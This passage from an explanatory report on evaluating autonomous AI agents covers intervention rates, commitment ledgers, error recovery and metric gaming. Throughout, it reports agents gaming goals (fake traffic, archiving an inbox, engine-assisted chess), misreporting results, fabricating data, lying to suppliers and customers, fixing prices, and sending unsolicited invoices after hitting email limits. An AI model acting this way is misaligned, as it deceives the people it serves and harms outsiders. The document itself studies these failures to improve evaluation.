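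Employees caught mistakes at the company's Stockholm café too. The agent Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. Observer reports that people then pointed out that the eggs would explode. This warning was a correction, unlike the baristas' coffee-making, which is part of the set-up.

### Interruptions in ordinary use

Much more data is available for Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers could follow whole Claude Code sessions, but for agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, they could examine only individual actions, of which they sampled 998,481. Claude classified the data, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying records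 by hand.

The study measures unattended work by the length of a turn, which is the time from when Claude starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. It did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic suggests that users' trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to the growth.

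These durations are hard to interpret as measures of autonomy because a faster model can do the same work in a shorter turn. They are also much shorter than the shop runs, partly because most people use Claude Code for short exchanges about software.

Users supervised Claude differently as they gained experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude could act without any manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
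| Turns in which the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users interrupt Claude more often than newer users do, but this doesn't necessarily mean that Claude performs worse for them. Anthropic's explanation is that newer users tend to approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This explanation is plausible, and it means that an interruption rate can't be interpreted without knowing the approval rules. Experienced users may also set Claude harder tasks, which could lead to more interruptions.

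Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and in response to slow, stuck or excessive work in 17%. At least 19% of interruptions had no clear connection to a fault, because users had received enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed the requirements (5%).

Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When Claude stopped itself, it did so 35% of the time to offer a choice between approaches and 12% of the time to request missing credentials or access. Scoring agents lower for asking questions would discourage a habit that Anthropic considers an important part of oversight.

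Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Together, these changes are better evidence of improvement than the fall in interventions alone, because users who were only paying less attention would be unlikely to succeed more often. However, Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and interventions per hour may not have fallen by the same 39% if sessions changed in length.

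For agents built by other companies, Claude identified some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic treats these estimates as upper bounds because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. An agent can therefore have less supervision on tasks where mistakes are harder to spot, which would lower its intervention rate.

### California's disengagement reports

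California spent more than a decade measuring interventions in self-driving cars. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode after the technology failed, or when safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Companies had to report the circumstances of each disengagement, who initiated it, and how many miles each car drove autonomously every month. The public could then calculate miles per disengagement.

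In 2019, Waymo averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement, Cruise 12,221, Zoox about 1,700 and Apple about 118 (Claims Journal, 2020). Apple had averaged about one mile the year before, but it had also greatly reduced its testing, so the increase does not necessarily mean that its cars had become a hundred times better.

Companies objected that they were driving under different conditions. Disengagements are more common in crowded cities than on highways, and Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco. In Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Vogt adds that companies were choosing easier places to test and give demonstrations in order to reduce their counts. He also says Cruise's drivers sometimes took over out of caution or as a courtesy to others on the road.

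The test drivers also differed. RAND's *The New AV Challenge* (2018) calls disengagements an imperfect measure because drivers vary in their attitudes to risk and in the instructions their employers give them. Chris Urmson, the head of the self-driving company Aurora, warned that judging a company by its disengagement rate could make drivers hesitate to take control. The 8% gap between Waymo and Cruise could easily have come from slightly more cautious drivers at Cruise.

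These critics had an interest in avoiding unflattering comparisons, and Jim McPherson, a transport lawyer, called some of their objections disingenuous. Waymo (2019) had publicised a 50% fall in its disengagements a year before it dismissed the metric. But Waymo was still ahead of its main competitors when it dismissed the metric, so a poor result is a less likely reason for its criticism. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also said the reports were not meant for comparing companies.

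Counting disengagements alone hid large differences in severity. Google's early report on its self-driving cars, as Consumer Watchdog describes it, listed 341 disengagements. Technology failures caused 272, and drivers initiated the other 69 for safety reasons. The driver prevented the car from touching another object in only 13 of those 69.

Even the definition of a disengagement caused confusion. VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* relays critics' complaint that the definition let companies withhold some failures. When the DMV abolished the reports, it described the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, which is much broader than the written text. A company that followed the text would have reported different numbers from one that followed the DMV's reading, even if their driving was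 identical.

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies that test with a driver now have to report a takeover only when the driver is responding to a malfunction or loss of performance that prevents the system from driving reliably. For driverless tests, they must report vehicles that become immobilised. Reports are due monthly, with a 120-day phase-in after the rules take effect.

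The change removes the penalty for a cautious driver, but it gives companies more discretion in deciding what caused a takeover. The DMV made it after the industry asked for it. A similar rule would work badly for shop agents. No software malfunctioned when Claudius agreed to the onion contract, so an evaluator who counted only system failures would omit the correction.

The new requirement to report hard braking is easier to adapt. A company must report when a car in autonomous mode slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The car's instruments record this whether or not anybody intervened. For a shop agent, the equivalent could be every sale below cost or every payment to a new account. These events are not always mistakes, but they are recorded even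 when the supervisor isn't paying attention.

### Counting missed interventions

A low intervention rate can mean that an agent rarely needs help or that nobody notices when it does:

interventions made = interventions needed − interventions missed + unnecessary interventions

A count of interventions leaves out those that were needed but never made. The Village's team discovered fabricated claims in the agents' outreach emails only afterwards, so a count made during the campaign would have included no interventions for them, even though someone needed to stop the agents. The team later changed the agents' guidance, but that might have added only one intervention to the count for the whole episode.

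Reviewers can estimate the number of missed interventions by reading a random sample of the logs and counting the moments when somebody should have stepped in but didn't. Suppose two agents each run for 120 active hours, and reviewers read 24 hours from each run. They find one missed intervention for Agent A and four for Agent B. Since they read a fifth of each log, they multiply by five, which gives estimates of 5 missed interventions for Agent A and 20 for Agent B.

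| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions made | 9 | 3 |
| Missed interventions, estimated | 1 × 5 = 5 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Interventions needed, if all those made were necessary | 14 | 23 |
| Made per 100 active hours | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Needed per 100 active hours | 11.7 | 19.2 |
| Share of needed interventions made | 64% | 13% |

Agent B looks three times better on the usual measure, but it probably needed more help. The evidence is weak, because a difference between one and four missed interventions would often arise by chance. For Agent B, the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 51 missed interventions over the whole run. Reading more of the logs would narrow this interval.

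Reviewers can make better use of their time by reading every payment, contract and message to a stranger, then sampling the routine work. To estimate total mistakes, they should scale up only the count from the sample, because the mistakes in the rest have already been counted in full.

Hindsight can make almost any decision that led to a loss look like one that someone should have stopped. To reduce this bias, the evaluator can show reviewers the log only up to the moment of decision and have two of them apply the same written rule independently. Reviewers should assess actual interventions in the same way, because a nervous supervisor can make a capable agent look dependent by intervening unnecessarily.

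The sample should include hours from every week of the run. Supervisors may pay less attention after several quiet weeks, so their interventions could become rarer while the agent's mistakes continue at the same rate. If reviewers find two missed interventions in the first week's sample and eight in the last week's equally large sample, a falling intervention rate is poor evidence that the agent has improved.

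## Commitments kept and errors recovered from

An owner can stop checking an agent's work only if the agent does what it said it would do and corrects its own mistakes. An evaluator can count both from the messages and notes of a run. These counts are easy to distort, because an agent can avoid breaking commitments by making none, and the evaluator will miss any mistakes that nobody found.

### Building the ledger

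The evaluator builds a commitment ledger by reading the agent's messages, public posts and notes in date order and copying each commitment into its own row. The example rows are invented.

| Made | Commitment | To whom | Due | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | Refund a customer today | Customer | Day 2 | Kept | Payment record, day 2 |
| Day 5 | Send the signed order by day 7 | Supplier | Day 7 | Kept late | Email sent on day 9 |
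| Day 6 | Count the stock every week | Itself | Day 13, then weekly | Broken on day 13 | No count in the log |
| Day 8 | Hold a tasting on day 20 | Customers | Day 20 | Withdrawn with notice | Cancellation posted on day 14 |

A statement counts as a commitment only if an evaluator can check whether the agent kept it. Anthropic reports that when a customer asked its shop agent, Claudius, for a Scottish soft drink, the agent said only that it would "keep [the user's] request in mind", which is too vague to check. A promise the agent cannot possibly keep, such as Claudius's offer to deliver orders in person, still counts because customers may rely on it.

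Many promises have no date, so the evaluator needs to set a default deadline before the run, such as two working days for "I'll get back to you soon". Offering a new date after the old one has passed doesn't repair the broken promise. A withdrawal counts as notice only if it reaches the other party in time for them to make other plans. The evidence should come from payment records, delivered messages or the other party, not from the agent's own notes.

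### One ledger, several rates

Suppose a ledger contains 40 commitments at the end of a run. The agent kept 22 on time, kept 6 late and broke 7. The other 5 are not yet due.

| Rule | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kept on time, out of those due | 22 ÷ 35 | 63% |
| Kept at all, out of those due | 28 ÷ 35 | 80% |
| Kept on time, out of all made | 22 ÷ 40 | 55% |

The 63% figure is the best default. The 80% figure suits promises where lateness does little harm, such as a reply to a newsletter reader, but not the delivery of a birthday cake. The 55% figure counts a promise due next month as a failure today, so an agent scores lower for making plans near the end of a run. It is still useful as a lower limit on the final on-time rate, which will be 55% if the agent breaks all five remaining promises and 68% if it keeps them all on time.

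With 35 commitments due, the 95% interval around 63% runs from about 46% to 77%, and it would be wider if one forgotten file had caused several of the failures.

A report should count withdrawn commitments separately. If the agent had cancelled three of the seven broken promises in good time, excluding them would raise the rate to 22 ÷ 32, or 69%. An agent could raise it further by cancelling every commitment that proved difficult.

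An agent can also score well by promising very little. Suppose two agents each receive 50 reasonable requests from customers. The first makes 35 promises and keeps 22 on time. The second makes five and keeps them all. The second keeps 100% of its promises and the first only 63%, but the first meets 44% of the requests on time and the second only 10%. Evaluators can correct for this by publishing both percentages. If there are few requests, they can give both agents the same ten jobs with deadlines and score those.

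An agent can also inflate its rate of kept commitments by making easy promises, such as "I'll check that now". Reporting a separate rate for commitments that would lose somebody time or money if broken, as judged on the severity scale for failures, keeps these easy promises from obscuring how often the agent keeps the important ones.

### The attendance policy at Andon Market

Luna wrote an employee handbook for Andon Market after being asked whether the store had basic workplace rules. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* reports that under the handbook's attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness to shorter hours or dismissal. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late while working alone. Luna repeatedly excused the lateness. Once, when the employee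 expected to arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was "no problem at all", and the employee clocked in at 11:08.

The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports Andon Labs' explanation that the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. But Luna found it when the company asked for a thorough memory search, so the text had survived and Luna had not been consulting it. Luna then proposed a documented verbal warning because it had no record of an earlier formal step. It recommended parting with the employee only after Andon Labs told it that formal conversations had already taken place. Staff reviewed the decision and carried it out.

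The press accounts disagree on two points. Stan (2026) writes in *The AI store manager fired its first human* that Luna had been issuing warnings for months, while Mint reports that it had issued none. Luna's remark about the empty file supports Mint, although someone else may have held the conversations without Luna recording them. Stan also identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Andon Labs identifies it as Claude Opus 4.8 in a statement reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. Andon Labs is the better source.

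The episode is hard to score because the number of broken commitments depends on how the evaluator interprets the policy. The table assumes that all 17 late arrivals fell within 30 days.

| Reading of the policy | Broken commitments |
|---|---|
| The policy is one commitment, kept or not | 1 |
| Every three late arrivals require a warning | 5 |
| Every late arrival from the third onward requires a warning | 15 |
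| The policy permits a warning but does not require one | 0 |
| Late arrivals that Luna excused do not count | 0 |

The assumption about timing matters only for the second and third readings. The store opened on 1 April, and Andon Labs published its account 135 days later, on 14 August. That span covers at most five 30-day periods, so at least one period contained four or more of the late arrivals.

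The fourth reading depends on whether three late arrivals "could" result in a warning, as Mint reports, or "would" trigger one, as The Star reports. A ledger should quote a rule exactly. The fifth reading would let an agent cancel any rule by calling each breach an exception, so the evaluator should decide beforehand what counts as an excuse, such as notice given before the shift starts.

The fairest of these counts is one broken commitment, recorded with its duration, which runs from the third unexcused late arrival to the day Luna acted. The ledger should also record a human intervention, because Luna acted after a prompt. Pirate Wires (2026) quotes Andon Labs' admission that Luna "needed a nudge".

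Luna's records would have been a poor source for this count. According to TechFeed's Japanese summary of an article in The Decoder, Luna formally logged only six of the 17 late arrivals. The time clock recorded the employee's actual arrival times.

Forgetting doesn't explain everything, and leniency could have produced the same result. Even with the handbook in front of it, Luna first proposed a verbal warning, which is milder than the written warning that press accounts give as the policy's first step. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that in July, an employee who had announced a half-hour delay opened the store 91 minutes late, and Luna, by then running on Claude Fable 5, logged "no issue". IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* reports that Luna also forgot to arrange staff for the shop's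 opening, which is separate evidence of bad memory.

Andon Labs replayed the dismissal with seven leading models. The most advanced made the same decision as Luna, and weaker ones were more hesitant. As the press describes it, the replay tested what a model decides once someone has raised the question of dismissal. It provides little evidence of whether any of the seven would have raised the question unprompted, which Luna failed to do.

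### Promises to stop

An employee questioned Claudius's 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who were about 99% of its customers. Claudius conceded the point and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

An evaluator who checked the next morning would have marked this promise as kept. A promise to stop doing something has no due date, so the evaluator should either check it over a fixed period, such as 30 days, or record how long it lasted before the first breach. The evaluator should also count how often the agent was asked to break the promise, because thirty days without a discount is much stronger evidence if the agent refused forty requests than if no customer asked for one.

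### Remembering to act later

Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to do something at a future time or when a certain event occurs. Luna's policy depended on the second kind, because the third late arrival was the cue to act. Most benchmarks don't test either kind, because the agent receives the instruction when it is time to act.

*Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (Cai, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced StuLife, a benchmark that simulates a student's time at college, from enrolment to final exams. Earlier tasks affect later ones, and the agent has to manage its own timetable and start some activities without a prompt. The Proactive Initiative Score covers these self-started activities. GPT-5, the best model tested but now more than a year old, scored 17.9 out of 100 overall. That score also reflects coursework and campus navigation,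 so it isn't the share of appointments GPT-5 kept. Adding memory and prompting the agent to take initiative both improved the results, which suggests that part of the weakness lay in the set-up around the model.

An evaluator can build a small version of this test into a real run. For example, the agent might receive 20 delayed instructions in its first week, ten tied to a date, such as "renew the licence on day 18", and ten tied to an event, such as "email the supplier when fewer than ten candles are left". The scaffold reminds the agent of a random half of each group when they are due. If the agent completes nine of the ten with reminders and three of the ten without, it can do the jobs but often fails to start them. Asking it afterwards to recall the instructions it missed helps show why. If it can recall them, as Luna could after its search, a calendar or an automatic check of the rules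 may be enough. If it can't, the instructions were lost from its memory file.

### Four stages of recovery

An agent that orders the same crate of drinks twice can recover in four stages. It notices the duplicate order, works out that it misread a delivery email, cancels the duplicate, and reads the next such email correctly. Agents can fail at any stage, and a single recovery rate doesn't show which one.

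Suppose reviewers find 20 errors in a run. The agent noticed 14 of them and repaired 10 without human help, but 3 of those 10 happened again.

| Stage reached | Errors | Share of all 20 | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 14 | 70% | 70% |
| Repaired unaided | 10 | 50% | 71% |
| Repaired and not repeated | 7 | 35% | 70% |

A company could truthfully advertise any of the three percentages in the third column as its agent's recovery rate. The last column shows that the agent fails on about 30% of the remaining errors at each stage, so no stage is much weaker than the others. With only 20 errors, the 95% interval around the final 35% runs from about 18% to 57%.

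Even the 35% may be too high. The table omits errors that both the agent and the reviewers missed, and the agent didn't repair those. If there were ten, the true rate would be 7 out of 30, or 23%. An error repaired on the second-to-last day also has almost no chance to happen again, so a fair test checks for recurrence over the same number of similar situations after each repair, such as the next ten deliveries.

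The table has no row for diagnosis because an agent can repair an error without understanding it. Claudius stopped claiming to be a person only after its notes described a fictitious meeting in which Anthropic's security team told it that someone had modified it as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know how Claudius recovered, so there is little reason to expect the same recovery next time. A reviewer can mark each diagnosis as right, wrong or absent, and report how often a repair was based on a wrong one.

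Agents cannot repair every fault. In its post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna claims that it told its human board immediately when a checkout tool broke. If the log confirms this, the evaluator should record a correct handover rather than a failed recovery. Otherwise an agent would score better for tinkering with a payment system than for reporting the fault.

### Time to recovery and availability

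Time to recovery runs from when an error occurs until the agent is working correctly again. It helps to split this into the time the agent takes to notice the error and the time it takes to repair it, because better monitoring shortens only the first. If an error is still unrepaired when the run ends, its recovery time is censored, and leaving it out would make the agent look faster to recover than it is.

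Availability is the share of scheduled time in which the agent can do its job:

availability = working time ÷ (working time + time lost to failures)

If an agent has 120 scheduled hours and loses 2, 4 and 6 hours to three failures, its availability is 108 ÷ 120, or 90%. Another agent could also reach 90% with twelve one-hour failures. Customers of a shop would probably mind those less than a single twelve-hour failure, while someone who has to restart the agent every time would prefer the single failure.

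An agent's downtime is usually harder to detect than a server's, because the agent may look healthy while all its work rests on a mistake. The Village agents each lost more than eight hours this way to a contact list that o3 had made up. According to AI Village, o3 habitually filled gaps with plausible placeholder data and later treated it as real. A monitor that checked only whether the agents were running would have shown 100% availability. Counting the lost hours as downtime, each agent's availability was at most 60% if the goal lasted 20 hours, the shortest in the Village, and at most 90% if it lasted 80 hours, the longest.

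At two hours a day, those eight hours took at least four working days. A report that gives only active hours would understate the delay to the agents' event. AI Village doesn't say whether an agent or a person exposed the list, so we can't tell whether the team recovered unaided. It does report that the organisers removed o3 after it had kept spreading false information for months.

Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at a different stage, diagnosis. It noticed that its clicks weren't working but wrongly blamed the computer, and it believed itself trapped for two weeks. That period included ten weekdays, or 20 to 30 active hours on the Village's timetable at the time. Because it was looking for the fault in the wrong place, it couldn't fix the problem quickly, and people eventually had to step in. Its reports of broken software also led other agents to doubt their own computers.

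Agents on a team can correct one another as well as mislead one another. The Village agents later gave each other "therapy nudges" to break repetitive loops and to check where a bug really came from. Since no human was involved, this counts as unaided recovery for the team, but not for the agent that needed help. Comparisons between models therefore need separate recovery figures for teams and individual agents.

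### Recovery measured step by step

When a program scores every new version of an agent's work, researchers can see exactly when the work got worse, which is rarely possible when an agent runs a shop. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 36 tasks with this kind of scoring to study seven models. The agents had 2 to 12 hours to improve pieces of software or AI models, and each model attempted each task three times, for a total of 756 runs. Whenever a new version scored meaningfully lower than before, the researchers had an error that had arisen naturally, and they knew its size and where in the run it occurred.

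The Feedback Control score has two parts. Retention compares the final score with the best one reached during the run. Recovery measures how much of each loss the agent regained and how many steps this took, with a deduction for extra trial and error between saved versions. The two parts can diverge, as they did for four of the seven models.

| Model | Feedback Control | Scored versions per run | How often the score fell | Recovery credit |
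|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | 0.928 | 5.4 | 5.2% | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.920 | 11.6 | 8.4% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.920 | 2.5 | 6.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.858 | 10.1 | 13.4% | 61.4% |

LongCat-2.0 has the highest combined score of the seven models, although Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 recovered better when their scores fell. If a run's score never falls, its combined score consists only of retention, which favours an agent that tries few changes, just as a commitment rate favours one that makes few promises. Li and colleagues warn about this, so they publish the number of scored versions.

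Exposure also affects how reliable the recovery figures are. Each model had 108 runs. Multiplying the averages gives a very rough estimate of 19 falls for Gemini 3.1 Pro and nearly 150 for GPT-5.5, so Gemini's 32% recovery figure is based on much less evidence.

Li and colleagues also tested whether memory helps an agent avoid old mistakes. Near the middle of a run, they restarted the agent with the same piece of work but without its notes, comments or earlier conversation. Six of the seven models produced a better next version, on average, when they kept this record. In a second experiment, each model wrote down lessons from one task and used them on others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lessons stressed checking results and undoing bad changes, and the number of its runs that scored zero fell from 13 of 57 to none. Lessons can also cause errors. Opus 4.7 spent six rounds trying to reuse earlier results,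 a trick it had learned on another task, although the inputs in the new task hardly ever repeated.

These agents received a score whenever the checker ran, so noticing a setback took little skill. The results are therefore better evidence about how well agents repair setbacks than about how well they notice them. Claudius had no such score to alert it when it priced metal cubes below cost.

### Planted faults and natural errors

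An evaluator who doesn't want to wait for errors can plant them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, did this as part of a Princeton study of 15 models on two benchmarks, one of customer service and one of general assistance. They made tools time out, return errors or reject a login with a probability of 20%, then calculated:

fault robustness = success rate with faults ÷ success rate without faults, capped at 1

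An agent that completes 80% of its tasks normally and 72% with faults scores 0.90, the ratio of the two rates. Most of the models scored close to the maximum, so they could usually retry or find another way. The same models varied much more when the researchers only reworded the instructions.

The study also has a measure related to whether agents notice their own errors. After each task the agent rated its confidence. The researchers then paired every success with every failure and calculated how often the success had the higher rating. A value of 0.5 would be no better than chance. On this measure, recent models have generally improved in the customer service tasks, but not noticeably in the general ones. An agent can therefore cope well when a tool reports an error and still not realise that its own answer is wrong.

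One successful recovery is also weak evidence that the next will succeed. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models, and overall reliability had improved only slightly over two years of new releases.

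Neither study directly shows how well recovery from planted faults predicts recovery from natural ones, because Rabanser and colleagues planted faults and Li and colleagues recorded natural setbacks on different tasks. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro appear in both studies, and their recovery credit for natural setbacks ranged from 32% to 71%. A test on which most models score near the maximum could hardly have predicted such a spread, though Gemini's figure is uncertain.

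The kind of fault probably matters more than who caused it. A timeout is easy to detect, and the right response is usually to try again. The most damaging errors in the field runs were false beliefs that the agents had produced themselves, such as those about the contact list and the broken computer, and no error message contradicted them. Good results with planted timeouts are a reasonable sign that an agent will recover from natural ones, but poor evidence that it would have questioned the contact list.

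Evaluators can plant less obvious faults, such as a false line in the agent's memory file, an unannounced price change, or a supplier that confirms an order but never ships it. In a live shop, evaluators need to limit the possible losses and have someone ready to undo the faults. Planting faults is worth the trouble when comparing agents, because every agent gets the same ones. Natural errors differ between agents, so a careful agent that makes only hard-to-fix mistakes can have a lower recovery rate than a careless one that makes many easily fixed ones.

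Evaluators can also check the two kinds of evidence against each other. If several agents run the same simulated shop, the evaluator can rank them by how well they recover from planted faults, and again by how well they recover from their own errors of the same type. Similar rankings would justify using planted faults as a substitute for that type of error, but not for other types.

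## Checking the numbers and combining them

Agents can raise their score on almost any measure without producing the result it normally indicates. An evaluator has to catch this before combining several measures into one score, because the combined score doesn't show which measure was wrong.

### Numbers without the results

Bottleneck Labs told its seven agents to make as much money as they could. In 72 hours they sent 2,797 emails and $12,431 in invoices, but no outsider paid them anything. Qwen 3.8, which offered paid audits of public code repositories, accounted for nearly all of the invoiced amount. When its email account reached a sending limit, it subscribed to a second email service, which blocked it after another 113 messages. It then turned to Stripe, which emails every invoice to the customer, and sent 50 invoices of $49 to $599 to people who had ordered nothing. It had considered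 whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action". Grok 4.5 did the same with $81 in invoices. Invoices normally indicate orders, but these agents used them as advertisements after running out of other ways to send them.

Other agents inflated the measured numbers directly. etailment reports that when spam filters hindered Muse 1.2's promotion of a résumé service, it ordered 6,000 fake page views through a bot-traffic service's free trial. Grok paid itself $5. In Bottleneck Labs' earlier 24-hour run, GPT-5.6 Sol hired 50 app testers to raise its user count and gave them an incentive to buy the app. If they had bought it, the business would have been paying people to become its customers. Even if the $99.50 campaign brought in all five new users, each one cost about $20.

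The experimenters' own counts need checking too. Grok advertised a résumé-rewriting service to job seekers whose addresses it had collected from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Bottleneck Labs reports about 780 addresses in one place and 373 in another. The larger figure may cover several threads and the smaller only one. Bottleneck Labs also counts 11 authentic visitors for all seven agents, while etailment credits GPT-5.6 Sol alone with 48 unique visitors. Both could be right if most of the 48 were bots, but a reader can't tell how many people the agents reached.

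Some AI Village agents met the wording of a goal but not its purpose. Gemini 3 Pro emptied its inbox by archiving everything, and DeepSeek checkmated its opponent by playing Stockfish's moves. Both results would pass a check of the final state, so evaluators can detect the problem only from a record of the steps in between.

### Profit at other people's expense

Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in Vending-Bench 2 in early 2026, with an average balance of $8,017.59, compared with $5,478.16 for Gemini 3 Pro. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, Andon Labs credited the model's skill at negotiating, setting prices and building a network of suppliers. But according to Inc., Andon Labs also wrote that the model "took concerning actions more often than prior models". These included fixing prices, deceiving competitors, exploiting a desperate one, and lying to suppliers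 about buying only from them and to customers about refunds.

It is hard to tell how much of the money came from this misconduct. Radio Royal reports that, by its own account, the model saved hundreds of dollars through "refund avoidance", well short of its $2,539 lead over Gemini 3 Pro. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* lists price coordination among the ways the model reached its balance, probably by mistake. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* places the cartel in the Arena, a separate version of the simulation with rival machines. The lies to suppliers may have been worth more than the refund avoidance, though an honest negotiator could have won some of the same discounts.

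The agent was told that it would be judged "solely on your bank account balance", so the balance is a fair measure of how well it followed its instructions, but a poor guide to whether a shop owner should hire it.

A high balance does not prove misconduct, so an evaluator has to look at how the agent earned it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that formed fewer cartels than its predecessors and dropped most of their other misconduct, but also earned less. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest average balance of any model, never lied.

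### Costs that move to another line

When Seymour Cash became chief executive in Project Vend, the shop cut its discounts but gave more refunds and store credits. This is substitution, because the agents cut the giveaway that the evaluator might have been watching and increased others. Anthropic does not give the dollar amounts, so the following example uses invented amounts in the proportions it reported.

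| Concession | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts, $2 each | 100 = $200 | 20 = $40 |
| Free items, $10 each | 20 = $200 | 10 = $100 |
| Refunds, $15 each | 10 = $150 | 30 = $450 |
| Store credits, $15 each | 10 = $150 | 20 = $300 |
| Total | $700 | $890 |

Discounts fell by 80%, but the shop's total concessions rose by 27%. If sales rose from $5,000 to $8,000 over the same period, however, concessions fell from 14% of sales to 11%. Evaluators can account for both effects by listing, before the run, every way an agent could give up the same money, and measuring the total as a share of sales.

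An agent can also replace a problem that is measured with one that isn't. An agent told to reduce refunds could ignore complaints, and one judged on how often it asks for help may guess instead. Each target therefore needs a second measure that would get worse if the agent did this, such as unanswered complaints for refunds or avoidable errors for requests for help.

### False reports

Agents also report results that don't exist. Seymour Cash announced that it had gone from nothing to "$527+infinite pipeline across 4 continents" in under 13 hours, though the shop never had branches on more than two continents. Futurism's *AI From Accounting* reports that Ratliff, who ran a company staffed by AI agents, kept hearing about work that didn't seem to have happened. He eventually told his AI chief technology officer that he wanted to hear only about "the stuff that's real".

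False reports are easy to undercount. The AI Village team searched its agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent stated an intent to fabricate something, such as a web address. Such a search misses false claims like o3's, because o3 had forgotten that its placeholder data was fake. It may also miss the charity partnerships that Claude agents invented in their outreach emails.

Reviewers can estimate how many of an agent's claims are false by checking a random sample against the records. Suppose the agent's reports contain 600 factual claims and reviewers check 60. If 5% of all the claims are false, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one false claim. If the reviewers find six false claims, they would estimate that 10% of all the claims are false, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 20%.

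Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79, then told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. That is clearly a lie under this rule, whereas a misremembered price would not be. The distinction helps in judging the agent's character, but a supplier loses the same amount of money either way, so evaluators should publish the number of false statements as well as the number of lies.

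### Records and exclusion rules

The evaluator should choose a record that the agent doesn't write and download it through their own account, since an agent with full control of a computer can edit files, delete emails and cancel orders.

Even when the records are genuine, the evaluator needs rules, written before the run, about what to leave out. Grok really did pay itself $5, and a web server would log 6,000 bot visits just as it logs any others.

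| Claimed result | Record | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Bank and payment company | Unpaid invoices, refunded sales, money from the agent or the experimenters |
| Visitors | Web server's log | Bots, bought traffic, the agent's own visits |
| New users | App's account database | Paid testers, duplicate accounts |
| Partnerships | Written confirmation from the partner | Anything that only the agent describes |
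| Cleared inbox | Archive and sent mail | Messages that needed a reply and got none |
| Chess wins | Log of the programs the agent ran | Games with an engine's help, if the aim is to test the agent's own play |

No list of rules written in advance will cover every trick. Few people would have thought to prohibit using invoices as advertising. When an agent finds a new trick, the evaluator can publish the result with and without it and add a rule for the next run.

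A rule's effect also depends on how thoroughly the evaluator looks for violations. Anthropic (2026) lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on HLE, an exam of expert-level questions, from 53.1% to 53.0% after an improved detector found three more instances of cheating. That change was small, but METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR treated cheating. Evaluators who improve their detection should also rerun it on older results, because otherwise the newest agent may look worse only because they examined it more closely.

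### A ledger of harm to outsiders

Profit and completion scores omit most of the harm a run does to people outside it. A side-effect ledger lists each harmful act in its own row, with the number of people affected, what they lost, and whether anyone remedied the harm. Here are three entries from the field runs.

| Act | People reached | Loss | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's invoices | Up to 50 | $12,350 demanded, none of it paid | Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices |
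| Grok's emails to job seekers | 373 or about 780 | Time and annoyance; one person reported about three emails a day | Bottleneck Labs halted the run and disabled the account |
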